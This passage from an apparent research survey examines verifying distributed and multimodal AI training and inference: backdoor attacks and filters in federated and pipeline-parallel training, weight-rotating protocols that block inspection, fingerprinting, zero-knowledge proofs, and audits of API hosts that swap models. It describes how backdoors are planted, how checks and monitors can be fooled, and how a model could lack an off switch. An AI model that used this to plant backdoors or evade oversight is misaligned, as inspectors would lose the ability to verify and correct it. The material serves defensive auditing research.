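These results probably overstate how well the defence would work against an unfamiliar attacker. The classifier's training examples seem to come from the same datasets as the harmful updates in the test, although the researchers removed overlapping examples. The parties' adapters must also start from the same random values as the adapters used to train the classifier, and a different base model may need a new classifier. The best version of the defence relies on each party to train a second adapter solely for checking, which a harmful party may not do honestly.

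The classifier also needs access to each party's update, so it can't be combined with secure aggregation in the simple form described above. The parties would have to either show the coordinator their updates or give up this way of filtering them.

It is hard to say which defence is best overall. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in federated learning, notes that studies have used such different set-ups that fair comparisons were difficult. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) says that research on backdoor attacks often makes strong assumptions and tests only a narrow range of conditions.

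### Why an honest party can look suspicious

Parties with different modalities make filtering harder still. A party that has only images will mostly change the weights that process images, while a party that has only text will mostly change others. Suppose a model has just two weights, one for images and one for text, and five parties send these updates:

| Party | Image weight | Text weight |
|---|---|---|
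| A, honest, text only | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B, honest, text only | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| C, honest, text only | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| D, honest, images only | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| E, harmful, text only | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The median is 0.0 for the image weight and 0.9 for the text weight. D's update is about 1.35 away from the median, and E's is 0.3 away. A filter that rejects every update more than 1 away would remove the honest party D's update and keep the harmful party E's. The average of the remaining updates is 0.0 for the image weight, so the model would learn nothing from D's images.

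Taking the median of each weight's update instead of rejecting whole updates wouldn't help. If seven of ten parties have no images and send zero for every image weight, the median is zero whatever the other three send. The coordinator could instead compare each party only with others that have the same modality, but no other party has D's modality. Small groups are also easier to take over. If two of the three parties with images are harmful, they make up 20% of all parties but 67% of their group.

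The closest experiments test parts of this problem. *FedGraph* studied language models, but its finding that honest updates are widely spread suggests that a larger spread would make distance an even worse guide to which updates are malicious. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a defence designed to depend less on the parties having similar data. It groups the updates and filters out suspicious ones, then uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to remove remaining backdoors from the combined model. The second step doesn't depend on who sent which update, so it might still help if the filter makes mistakes. However, the defence addresses differences in the kinds of examples the parties have, not differences in their modalities.

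A direct test would keep the harmful party the same, replace one honest text-only party with an honest image-only party, and count how often the filter rejects the replacement. It should also measure how well the final model performs on image tasks, because a filter could produce a safe model by excluding every party that has images.

### Harm from a party that holds only some layers

Parties can also train a model together using pipeline parallelism, in which each party runs one stage, a group of neighbouring layers, and passes activations forward and gradients back. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) found that a malicious party controlling one of the four stages of Llama-3.2-1B could reduce safe behaviour from 80% to 6% when a trigger was present. The backdoor still worked in 60% of cases after further safety training.

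The attack hardly affected the model's error on its normal training task. Ersoy and colleagues leave defences that work during training to future research, so their safety training tests only how well the model can be repaired afterwards.

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, tested a defence for this kind of training. They place trusted computers between the stages to check the activations and corrections that pass through. For activations, each checker keeps a running average,

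m_new = 0.9 m_old + 0.1 h,

where h is the current average over all workers at that stage. If the old average is 2.0 and the current one is 2.4, the new average is 2.04. The checker flags a worker whose values are too far from the running average, and bans it after repeated or very large deviations.

In one experiment, 128 workers trained a text model with 0.6 billion parameters, and three of the eight workers at each attacked stage were harmful. On one dataset, the system caught 92.3% of the harmful workers, and 83.7% of the workers it banned were harmful. These percentages match catching 36 of 39 harmful workers and banning seven honest ones. The final error was 3.831, compared with 3.821 without an attack. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the system caught only 68.6% of the harmful workers, but the error was still close to normal, at 3.714 compared with 3.668.

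Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do little damage, and their results generally support this for the kind of damage they measured. However, they tested attempts to disrupt training, and a backdoor doesn't need to disrupt it. Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor barely changed the error, so a low error doesn't rule out hidden behaviour in a model. The results also don't show whether the checkers would have noticed that backdoor.

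The checks would also need testing with images. Visual tokens often have much longer vectors than text tokens, so if the running average came mostly from text, an honest worker that processed many images might look like an attacker. Keeping a separate average for each modality could help, if the checker knows which positions contain visual tokens.

### Models that no participant holds in full

Splitting the layers lets people train models that are too large for any one of their computers. The main obstacle is the amount of data they have to exchange. In Pluralis-8B, a text model from the start-up Pluralis Research, 32 layers are divided into seven stages, and each token's vector has 5,120 numbers (*Agora*, 2026). At two bytes per number, an 80-megabit home connection could send about 980 of these vectors a second. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), who work at the company, report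 in *Subspace Networks* that their compression method reduces communication by up to 100 times, which would raise the rate to at most about 98,000.

In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) avoid exchanging activations during training. They give each block of layers its own task, predicting the correct text from a noisy version of it, so a worker can train one block without waiting for the others. In each round, workers receive the current weights of their block, train it and send back an update. The coordinator averages the updates for each block and assembles the blocks to test the whole model. No worker needs the full model, but the coordinator has it and could give it to an inspector.

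On a small text dataset, the best model had an error of 1.359, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training. The claimed memory saving is less convincing. Toth and Oprisa compare about 0.2 gigabytes of training state for one block with about 100 for the "full stack", but this model has three blocks of equal size, so its full training state should be about 0.6 gigabytes. The larger figure must refer to a much bigger model.

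Each block predicts words directly, and its worker has the table needed to read those predictions. An inspector could therefore apply something like a logit lens at every block without help from whoever runs the last one. The experiments don't test how informative these readings would be.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, go further and try to prevent anyone from ever assembling the weights. They reason that if participants could take the finished model and leave, nobody would pay to use it through the shared system, and the people who supplied the computers couldn't recover their costs. The code and training data could still be public.

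The method changes the weights without changing what the model does. Suppose the first stage multiplies its input by 3 and the second multiplies by 4, for a product of 12. The parties double the first number and halve the second, giving 6 and 2. Later they multiply the first and divide the second by 5, giving 30 and 0.4. The product is still 12, but someone who combines the old 6 with the new 0.4 gets 2.4.

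In a real model, the parties use a random matrix T. If V is the last matrix of one stage and U the first matrix of the next, they replace them with

V′ = VT and U′ = T⁻¹U.

The two changes cancel out, because V′U′ = VU. The parties then delete T and repeat this with a new matrix, for example every 30 seconds. After 10,000 changes, two small text models performed almost exactly as before. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched parts took at least 60% of the computing needed to train it from scratch. Long and colleagues simulated all of this on one machine, so the overhead could be higher over real networks.

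Kryś and colleagues mention two broader benefits of decentralised training: models could be trained on private data that never leaves its owners, and cheap, collectively owned models could limit the power of a few large companies. They also warn that a fully decentralised model might have no obvious off switch.

### What an inspector can still do

Long and colleagues acknowledge that their design prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that this prevents safety evaluations such as checking activations for unwanted correlations. This is largely true for an inspector without help from the participants. Suppose a probe reads the first number of an activation and raises an alarm above 0.5. For the activation (0.9, 0.1), it reads 0.9 and raises the alarm. If the parties then rotate the activations by 90 degrees, the same input gives (−0.1, 0.9), so the probe reads −0.1 and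 raises no alarm.

A cooperating party could prevent this by treating the probe's weights w like its own and replacing them with T⁻¹w at every change. In the example, the probe would then read the second number and again get 0.9. The party could do this without revealing T to the inspector. Methods that compare activations with a large saved library, such as LatentLens, would be harder to maintain, because someone would have to convert every saved vector every 30 seconds.

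The values of individual MLP neurons don't change, because the new matrices cancel out before the neurons compute anything. The table shows whose cooperation each method needs. Its entries follow from the equations, because Long and colleagues did not test any interpretability methods.

| Method | Ordinary split by layers | Split with changing matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Nobody's, if the model is open to users | Nobody's, if the model is open to users |
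| Reading MLP neurons | The party running the layer | The party running the layer |
| Residual stream probe | The party running the layer | The same party, which must convert the probe at every change |
| Logit lens | The parties running the layer and the output matrix | The same parties and all those in between, to convert the activations |
| Activation patching | The party running the patched layer | The same party, with both runs between two changes |
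| Attribution graph | One party for every stage | One party for every stage, all between two changes |
| Studying a private copy | One party for every stage | One party for every stage at the same moment, against the protocol's rules |

An inspector who joined as an ordinary participant wouldn't get much further. Suppose a model has seven stages, with ten copies of each, and someone who controls one in 1,000 of the computers keeps rejoining. By Long and colleagues' approximate formulas, the chance of collecting every stage within 50 changes would be about 0.8% if the weights stayed compatible. Because the matrices change, the chance of collecting a set that fits together is about one in a billion.

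Asking for cooperation is more promising. If a single party runs each of the seven stages, and each party independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all seven agree is 21%. If three parties have copies of each stage, the inspector needs only one of the three to agree, and the chance of covering all seven stages rises to about 95%. But the protocol assigns stages at random without telling participants which one they have, so the inspector would first have to find out whom to ask.

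## Checking what was computed by replay, fingerprint and proof

A party that cooperates with an inspector may still misreport what it ran. It could have used a cheaper model, stored the weights at lower precision or added a hidden instruction to the prompt, and the reply might look much the same. The methods in this section check whether the reported computation took place. Nearly all the tests used text models, a few of which were split across GPUs, and one study deals with images.

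### Why replay fails bit for bit

The obvious check is to run the same model on the same input and compare the results. This would be easy if computers did exact arithmetic. But models use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of an addition can change the total:

(10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ = 0, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1.

In the first sum, 10²⁰ + 1 rounds back to 10²⁰ and the 1 disappears.

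Splitting a model across machines can change the order of addition in the same way. Suppose three machines hold shares of 1,230, 23.4 and −1,230, and each rounds to three significant digits. If the first two machines add their shares first, 1,253.4 rounds to 1,250 and the total is 20. If the first and third add theirs first, the total is 23.4.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The temperature was set to zero, which makes a model always choose its highest-scoring token. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

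Thinking Machines found that such differences come from changes in batch size, though many engineers blame processors finishing in an unpredictable order. A serving engine processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the engine adds numbers. The same batch gives the same result every time, but users can't control how many other people are using the service.

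The researchers rewrote the affected operations so that batch size no longer changed the order of additions, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with an 8B model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with their first version and 42 seconds with an improved one. They did not cover additions across several devices, though they expect the same principles to apply.

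An inspector can replay a computation exactly if they can copy the operator's hardware, software and way of splitting the model. A check run on different machines has to tolerate some numerical noise.

### What TOPLOC stores and compares

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fingerprint of the model's activations. For every 32 generated tokens, the operator saves the 128 largest values of the activation vector after the last layer. Rounding disturbs small values more, so the large ones are easier to reproduce.

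Saving each value with its position would take six bytes. TOPLOC instead saves the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through the points, at two bytes each. With two points, the polynomial is a line. If positions 1 and 3 hold the values 5 and 9, the line is y = 2x + 3, and the operator saves 2 and 3. An inspector who reruns the model and finds the largest values at positions 1 and 3 can recover 5 and 9 from the line. If the inspector's largest values are elsewhere, the line gives numbers that probably won't match them. The full fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, while the complete vectors for Llama-3.1-8B would take 262 kilobytes.

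A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much where the exponents agree.

Ong and colleagues tested honest runs with two types of GPU, with the model on one GPU or split over two, and with three implementations of attention. Honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while runs with a different model had at least 125 and runs with a hidden instruction to praise tacos had at least 67. The check therefore made no errors in these tests. But they chose its thresholds after analysing error statistics from the same tests, so the error rate on new hardware could be higher.

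Creating the fingerprint added 0.26 milliseconds per token for a 13B model. The inspector still has to run the model, but can process the whole reply in one pass instead of generating it token by token. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check text generated on untrusted machines during training, and reports that checking was up to 100 times faster than generating.

The validators could also check a random sample of batches. Suppose a machine cheats on one batch in ten and the validators check 5% of all batches. They then have a 0.5% chance of catching the machine on any given batch, and the chance that they never catch it in 1,000 batches is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

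TOPLOC is less reliable at detecting small changes. It separated 8-bit from 16-bit computation by only a narrow margin, and Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning or minor changes to a prompt to be much harder to detect. This matters for safety because Tao and colleagues' experiments showed that a small change to the weights can remove a model's refusals.

A matching fingerprint also doesn't prove that the named model generated the text. An operator can generate the reply with a cheaper model, run the named model over the finished text, and save the resulting activations. They will match because the named model did process that text.

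When several parties each run some of the layers, the party with the last layers can make the fingerprint. The fingerprint depends on everything the earlier parties computed, so it covers the whole chain, but a mismatch doesn't reveal who caused it. Fingerprints at every handover would narrow down which party was responsible.

### Comparing the words themselves

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check the choice of words as well. At temperatures above zero, many serving engines add random noise to the score of each vocabulary entry and pick the highest result. For entry i, the noisy score is

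z_i = l_i + T·g_i,

where l_i is the model's score, T is the temperature and g_i is the noise. A number called the seed determines all the noise, so an operator and an inspector with the same seed get the same g_i. The inspector reruns the model on the reply and computes, for each token,

gap = (highest z) − (z of the operator's token).

Suppose the inspector computes scores of 7.2 for "dog", 7.1 for "cat" and 2.0 for "piano". If the operator's reply has "cat", the gap from the top score is 0.1, which rounding could explain, whereas "piano" would leave a gap of 5.2. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens. The operator only has to store the text and the seed.

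With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. At a false alarm rate of at most 1%, this method (Token-DiFR) detected 4-bit compression of the model within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting 8-bit storage of the attention cache, a subtler change, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Mixed hardware made the method less sensitive. When Karvonen and colleagues treated two types of GPU as equally valid, the standard version could no longer reliably distinguish temperatures of 1.0 and 1.1 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, although it could when both sides used the same set-up. Giving more weight to rare large gaps also helped.

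Running this model in the Transformers library instead of vLLM also changed the scores about as much as compressing the cache did. The study's main definition of honest behaviour excluded Transformers. In any network with mixed software, someone would have to decide which libraries count as honest, and a broader definition would make cheating easier to hide.

Their second method, Activation-DiFR, resembles TOPLOC. The operator multiplies an activation vector a by a random matrix P, which both sides can generate, and saves the much shorter result. The inspector recomputes the activation as â and measures

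distance = ‖Pa − Pâ‖.

This method detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. In the hardest test, with a compressed cache and different GPUs, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 32 for similar accuracy. Like TOPLOC, it can't show which model chose the words.

All these checks require the weights and the full prompt, and Token-DiFR also requires the seed. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model have none of these in full. An inspector inside the company could have them.

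### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in a protected area of memory and report what they ran. The chip computes a hash, a short code that changes if the software or weights change, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. An inspector checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved model. The chip runs the model in the ordinary way, and nobody has to repeat the computation.

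In return, the inspector has to trust the manufacturer. Song notes that someone could steal the manufacturer's keys, exploit a fault in the chip's built-in software, or learn secrets from side effects such as timing. The protection also ties a service to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to some other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs.

If a model runs on several machines, every machine and every connection between them needs this protection. If the connections are unprotected, an operator could run approved software on every machine and still alter the activations sent between them.

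*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring and controlling deployed models and concludes that none is adequate against an operator with the resources of a state. An earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), proposes that the standard be hardware that reveals tampering, since no chip can prevent all tampering. This would suit inspectors who can examine the chips in person.

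### How a proof can be cheaper to check than to make

A cryptographic proof lets someone check a computation without repeating it and without trusting a chip. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, and there is a simple way to check a product C = AB. The inspector picks a random vector r and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the operator claims 51 instead of 50, and the inspector picks r = (1, 2). Then Br = (17, 23) and A(Br) = (63, 143), but multiplying the claimed product by r gives (63, 145), so the claim is false.

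For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the standard method of multiplying them takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. The operator has to commit to C before learning r, or it could choose an error that r doesn't reveal. Practical systems build on related ideas and also use a commitment to the weights, so that the inspector doesn't need the matrices.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the computation of whole replies from models with about 32 billion parameters. The proofs use whole numbers, so *Sable* first converts the model to a version without floating-point steps. It then works with remainders after division by a prime of about 2³¹. Different numbers can leave the same remainder, as 9 and 2 do after division by 7, and this can hide errors. *Sable* therefore also has to prove that the relevant numbers stay below the prime.

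On one GPU, a proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds, and a proof for 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds. Making a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the converted model and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. The proof is about 141 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. Solberg calculates that zkLLM, an earlier system that produced proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters, takes 40 to 64 times as long per parameter and token as *Sable*.

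The proof applies only to the converted model, whose most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. The converted versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. None of these figures measures refusals, so an inspector would have to repeat the safety tests on the converted model.

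*Sable* also reveals some information about the weights. This doesn't matter for open models, but Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this, since it reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

The largest model in these papers is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's FlashProve can prove the model's computations in zero knowledge. According to Solberg, one H100 proves about 111 tokens a second in windows of 1,024 tokens, and each proof takes up 18.8 megabytes. By default, a proof checks only one output token, the most probable one after the window. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the operator has cut short passes as a genuine shorter reply. According to Song, proving a text takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary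 service takes to read it.

*FlashProve-Next*, Song's own proposal and not Anthropic's, keeps the original floating-point model and proves randomly chosen pieces of the computation. Its tolerance for rounding differences also lets larger errors through. At the default setting, an operator could get just under half of the computation wrong, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Lowering this limit from 50% to 10% multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. The design would catch an operator who answers with a much cheaper model, but it could miss a single changed word, which may matter to a safety inspector. The paper's complete proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds of GPU time, so the approach is far from frontier scale.

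*NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer and links them by hashes. This could suit a model split between parties, because each party could prove its own layers and the hashes would show that one party's output was the next party's input. But the paper measured proofs of a full layer only up to a width of 128 numbers, and extrapolated to the width of GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

None of these systems seems close to routine use. Ansari examined four large vendors and found that none offered zero-knowledge proofs of a model's replies. Ansari rated such proofs "requires R&D", which corresponds to roughly five to ten years of work. That estimate may be pessimistic given the results for Maverick, but a company would still have to decide that the proofs were worth dozens of times the computing.

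### Verifying training

A model computes a reply with one fixed set of weights, but training changes the weights at every step. To replay training, an inspector therefore needs the data in its original order, the random seeds and saved versions of the weights. The inspector can load one saved version, rerun the steps up to the next one and compare the resulting weights with those saved. Rounding differences are a bigger problem when replaying training than when checking a reply, because each training step starts from the result of the last.

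Replaying a whole run would take as much compute as the original run, so an inspector would have to pick segments at random. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer used forbidden data in ten. An inspector who replays 50 segments has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. That is poor protection against a backdoor, which may take only a little training to insert.

In federated learning, each party's data stays private, so only that party can replay its own training steps. If secure aggregation also hides the updates, the server can't compare a replay with what the party sent. In runs like INTELLECT-2's, where untrusted machines generate text for training, TOPLOC can check that text but not how it changes the weights.

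*zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers a cryptographic "proof of training". The developer commits to a saved version of the weights, an auditor chooses a text, and the developer proves how the model performs on it. For a 512-token text, proving took between 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model. Such a test can show that the committed weights perform as claimed, but it can't by itself establish which data produced them.

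Governments may want to know something simpler, such as whether a large training run took place. Ansari reviews the physical evidence that could show this. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. In one study, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model by analysing power use, network traffic and similar data. But the customers in that study weren't trying to hide anything, and accuracy falls when training is spread over several cloud companies. Power meters alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation.

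Chips could also keep a count of their operations that the owner can't alter. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such chips, and another four years to deploy enough of them. Even then, the count would show how much computing was done, but not what the model learned. The paper lists these counters and cryptographic proofs of training among the least developed of the mechanisms that treaties most need.

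### A valid check on an altered image

Suppose someone photographs a mushroom and asks whether it is edible. The base of the stem has a cup-like sheath, a warning sign of the deadly death cap, but the service crops it out of the photograph. The encoder turns the cropped picture into visual tokens, and the language model answers that the mushroom looks edible. A proof that starts from the visual tokens is valid, because the language model processed them correctly, but it doesn't cover the cropping, and the user still gets a dangerous answer.

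To rule this out, the check has to start from the user's file. The user's device could hash the photograph before sending it. The inspector would then check that the service resized that file in the agreed way, that the approved encoder processed the result, and that the encoder's output is what entered the language model. The table shows which of these steps each method can cover.

| Method | Image resizing | Encoder | Connection to the language model |
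|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, TOPLOC and DiFR | If the inspector starts from the user's file | If the inspector reruns the encoder | If the inspector reruns the encoder and doesn't take visual tokens from the operator |
| Secure hardware | If the resizing software runs on a protected chip | If the encoder runs on a protected chip | If the chips also protect what they send each other |
| *Sable* and *NanoZK* | No | No | No, because the proofs start from text tokens |
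| *FlashProve-Next* | The design fixes the user's file and the version of the preparation software | No published test with images | No published test with images |

Replay and fingerprints look the most promising for images, because an inspector can also run the encoder. In principle, a different picture should change the last layer's activations much as a different prompt does. But neither Ong and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested images. A small change to a photograph, such as one digit on a label, might shift the activations by less than the tolerance set for normal variation between honest runs.

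Checks that start from the user's file can also conflict with privacy. In SAGE, the original image stays on the smart glasses, so an outside inspector can't rerun the encoder on it. The glasses would have to supply a proof that the image was processed correctly, or contain a secure chip.

### Different images that become identical

Resizing can remove a detail that the answer depends on, even when the service works as intended. For example, a resize that averages neighbouring pixels turns a pair with values 100 and 100 and a pair with values 120 and 80 into the same single pixel of 100, so the model can't distinguish them.

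Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, built pairs of images that have opposite correct answers but become bit-for-bit identical after resizing. In one pair, the first image had three marks to count and the second had two. For images halved in size by bicubic resizing, a common method, they added multiples of the pattern 1, −3, 3, −1 across four neighbouring columns of pixels. The resizing turns this pattern into zero, so a mark made from it disappears.

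The method produced 15 pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 10 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 20 for VisualPRM-8B, with no failures. The researchers compared the models' scores on 18 of the pairs for the first two models and found them exactly equal. The 147 control attempts used patterns or settings that shouldn't work, and none produced an identical pair.

A monitor that receives only the resized image behaves the same way on both members of a pair, so its average accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50%. Neither more reasoning nor access to every activation and weight in the model can improve this. A hash of the original file would show which image the user sent, but the model would still give the same answer to both.

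Such pairs should rarely occur by accident. The researchers examined 20 bicubic settings, and the 17 that allowed their construction all shrank the image by a whole-number factor. Natural images rarely have a size that requires this, although an attacker can choose the size. The researchers first had to resize 200 benchmark images to a suitable size. They got 48 pairs from these, and the marks were clearly legible in only eight. The construction also fails if a model processes images at their original resolution.

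### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a program ran is not evidence that the program is safe. If a developer commits to a model with a backdoor, every reply from that model will pass the check, including those the backdoor produces. But an inspector who has probed and tested a private copy of the weights can use a proof or fingerprint to confirm that the public service runs the same weights. This is useful only if the inspection was good enough to find the problem.

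In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that audits based on a model's outputs alone support weaker conclusions than audits with access to its internals. With the weights and activations, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, look for the mechanism behind a behaviour, and fine-tune the model to find abilities that it doesn't normally show.

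Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, if secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that testers can't detect by querying it. An efficient tester who can't read the weights has only a negligible chance of finding an input where the classifier differs from the honest version. The result is about classifiers, not language models. A proof of execution wouldn't help such a tester, because it would only confirm that the backdoored classifier had produced each answer.

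## Observations of deployed services and real distributed training runs

Most of the checks in the previous section need something from the operator, such as a saved fingerprint, a seed or a proof. Researchers have also audited commercial services without this help, by comparing each service's answers with those of the model it claims to offer. These services run on many machines, and some of the models accept images, but the audits sent almost only text. The best-known decentralised training runs also produced text-only models, so the field evidence concerns distribution and barely covers multimodality.

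### Comparing a service with the published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can host the model and sell access to it. A host may store the weights at lower precision to save money, fine-tune them, or make a mistake in how it samples words, and customers may never be told. To check for such differences, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers from a service and from their own copy of the weights, and tested statistically whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

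They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same character. Let S_PP be the average similarity between two answers from the researchers' copy, S_QQ between two from the service, and S_PQ between one from each. Then

distance = S_PP + S_QQ − 2·S_PQ.

Suppose each answer is a single letter, and the researchers' copy gives A and B equally often. Two of its answers agree half the time, so S_PP is 0.5. If the service always gives A, S_QQ is 1, S_PQ is 0.5 and the distance is 0.5. If the service also gives A and B equally often, the distance is 0. An auditor can repeatedly compare two sets of answers from the same copy to find out how large a distance chance alone can produce.

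In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular company's version of one model, covering four Llama models and nine companies. Eleven differed from Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and on one test its Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints all passed. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded that company, but the researchers report that they shared nothing with any provider before publication.

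The result depended on the prompts. Fireworks' and Groq's versions of Llama-3.1 8B passed when continuing Wikipedia paragraphs but failed on programming tasks. An inspector who cares about refusals should therefore include harmful requests in the comparison. A failed test also doesn't mean the service is worse, because the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on the programming tasks.

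### Why an honest service can fail

Equality tests can miss real changes and can also reject services that run the right weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a successor to Gao and colleagues' test. It reports that none of the methods it compared could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, although they did detect hidden instructions designed to make a model ignore its safety training.

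Hidden instructions can also be harmless. A host might add "You are a helpful assistant" to every request, which changes the wording of the answers but not the weights. *AgentProv* (2026) found that, with such a prompt, Gao and colleagues' test wrongly rejected genuine models 67% of the time and the rank-based test 53%, according to the summary in Parikh's *Forty Questions* (2026). *AgentProv* instead offers the model several tools that do the same job and records which one it picks, on the theory that an added prompt needn't change this choice.

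Even a developer's own service may not match its published weights. *API-TAIL* (2026), another audit method, mentions a developer whose endpoint penalizes words that have already appeared in the answer, so anyone who runs the same weights without the penalty will get different text.

### Asking which model is answering

Parikh asked a simpler question, namely which known model the answers most resemble. He put 96 requests such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." to 94 models and counted each model's answers. For a new set of answers, every candidate model gets the score

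score = Σ log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)],

where n is how often the candidate gave that answer before, N is how many answers it gave to that question, and V is roughly the number of different answers that all models gave. The highest score wins. Suppose model A said "petrichor" in six of eight attempts, model B never did, and V is 20. The fraction is 6.1/10 for A and 0.1/10 for B, so one "petrichor" makes A 61 times as likely as B. With one answer to each of 40 questions, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases.

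Parikh then tested 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosts, and 92 matched the advertised model. In a separate test, 22 endpoints differed from other hosts of the same model, though 18 of those still matched the advertised model. Endpoints sometimes differed because some hosts ran a model with reasoning switched on and others with it off. This could matter for safety because switching reasoning off leaves no written reasoning to monitor.

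One of the four mismatches was an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick that answered like Google's Gemma 4. Maverick ranked only 91st of the 94 candidates. When asked, the endpoint usually gave its name as Gemma 4, which is weak evidence by itself because models often get such questions wrong. Billing gave stronger evidence, because three test messages were billed as 20, 43 and 24 input tokens. Hosts of Gemma 4 bill exactly the same counts, whereas other Maverick hosts bill 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was running Meta's official 8-bit release, but didn't explain the token counts. The endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter.

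On the day of the audit, four of ten Maverick requests that left the choice of host to OpenRouter were billed at Gemma's rate. An inspector who had studied Maverick's weights could have sent test requests to this service and drawn conclusions about the wrong model.

Another mismatch, in a service sold as Kimi K2.5, was probably the right model with reasoning switched off. Two other mismatches remain unexplained. One weakness of the method is that it must always choose a model it knows, even when the host is serving a different one. A host could also evade detection by recognising the published questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

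The bills also included tokens for text that customers hadn't sent. A one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 and 12 on GPT-4o. Most of the extra tokens came from a cache, so Grok probably received the same long text each time. Five other models gave the current date, although the customer hadn't supplied it and the bill showed no extra tokens. Because all requests went through OpenRouter, Parikh can't tell whether the developers or OpenRouter added this information. Either way, a behavioural test of such a service measures the model together with instructions that the inspector can't see.

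### Resold access to closed models

Closed models have no published weights to compare with, so Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used the developers' official services as the reference. They studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that promise access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't sell access. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested eight models at three of them.

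Of these 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one on sale, but not all of these matches suggest a cheaper substitute. Only four endpoints matched a model from another developer, such as one sold as GPT-5 that resembled the small open model GLM-4-9B. Two matched a larger OpenAI model than the one the customer had paid for, which would be unlikely to save the provider money. Some of the within-family matches may be errors or differences in version. In a controlled trial on three honest and three substituted endpoints, the fingerprinting method raised a false alarm in 3% of cases and missed 5% of the substitutions.

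The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are more worrying because a fingerprint match didn't guarantee the same behaviour. All three resellers' versions matched the right model, but they answered only about 37% of the questions in a medical exam correctly, compared with 83.82% for Google's own service. The researchers couldn't establish why. The resellers might have changed the settings, cut off the reasoning or sent some requests elsewhere.

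Safety results also differed. Under an attack that scrambles the order of letters in a request, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. Under another attack, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 through OpenAI. A researcher who used a reseller could therefore have reported that a model was safer or more dangerous than it is.

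### Services that change

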